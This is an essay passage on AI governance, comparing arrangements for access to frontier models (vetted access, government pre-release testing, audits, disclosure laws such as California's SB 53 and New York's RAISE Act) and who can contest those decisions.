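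Like the lag of open models, the gap between a company's internal and public models matters most when outsiders are in a contest, here with the company or its chosen partners. The company can also use its internal model to speed up its own research. Barak lists unequal access to the most advanced models among the ways a few people could gain political power over the majority, and he wants journalists, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee government to have strong AI too. Competition protects outsiders less here than in the public market, because they can't switch to a better model if every company keeps its best one private. But a company gains less from a model it can't control, so the gap in usable power may be smaller than the gap in capability.

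### Who decides, and who can appeal

Several arrangements lie between full release and permanent secrecy, and they differ in who decides on access and what anyone else can do about that decision.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can contest the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The developer | Rejected applicants, by asking the developer again |
| Voluntary delay for government testing | The developer, though officials decide which models qualify | The developer, by declining to take part |
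| Government order to withdraw a model | Officials | The developer, through negotiation or the courts |
| Outside audit | The auditor reports, and the developer or a regulator acts | Anyone who sees the report and has authority to respond |
| Legal duty to disclose | Legislators | The developer in court, and voters at elections |

Anthropic has made its vetted access more systematic since April. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, and life scientists have a separate programme. This is fairer than an invitation list, but Anthropic still writes the criteria and judges the applications, including any from organisations that compete with it. An independent panel could hear appeals without making the capability public. Anthropic suggested in April that a third-party body might eventually be best placed to run such large security projects.

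Delayed release gives the government access first. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June directs agencies to create a voluntary system for testing models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the NSA's director decides which models qualify, and developers can give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month of testing could reveal serious faults, but it also gives a security agency early use of a powerful hacking tool, and the public has no say in what the agency does with it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used mandatory export controls to withdraw Fable 5.

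An outside audit shifts less power than either of these, because an auditor can inspect a model without gaining the right to use it or control who else uses it. The audit's value depends on whether the auditor can see internal models and publish its findings. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already covers some internal use of AI models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests. A developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it releases that model. The public can therefore learn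 how a company says it handles its internal models, but not how many it has or what they can do.

The law may also miss some important models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer. If Anthropic counts calculations as the law does, those models fall outside the definition, however capable they are.

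Developers have to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, even if the model involved is unreleased. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers there to report within 72 hours. These reports help officials respond after something has gone wrong. When nothing has, outsiders still depend on company announcements and on employees willing to talk to reporters to learn how far a company's private models have moved ahead of its public ones.
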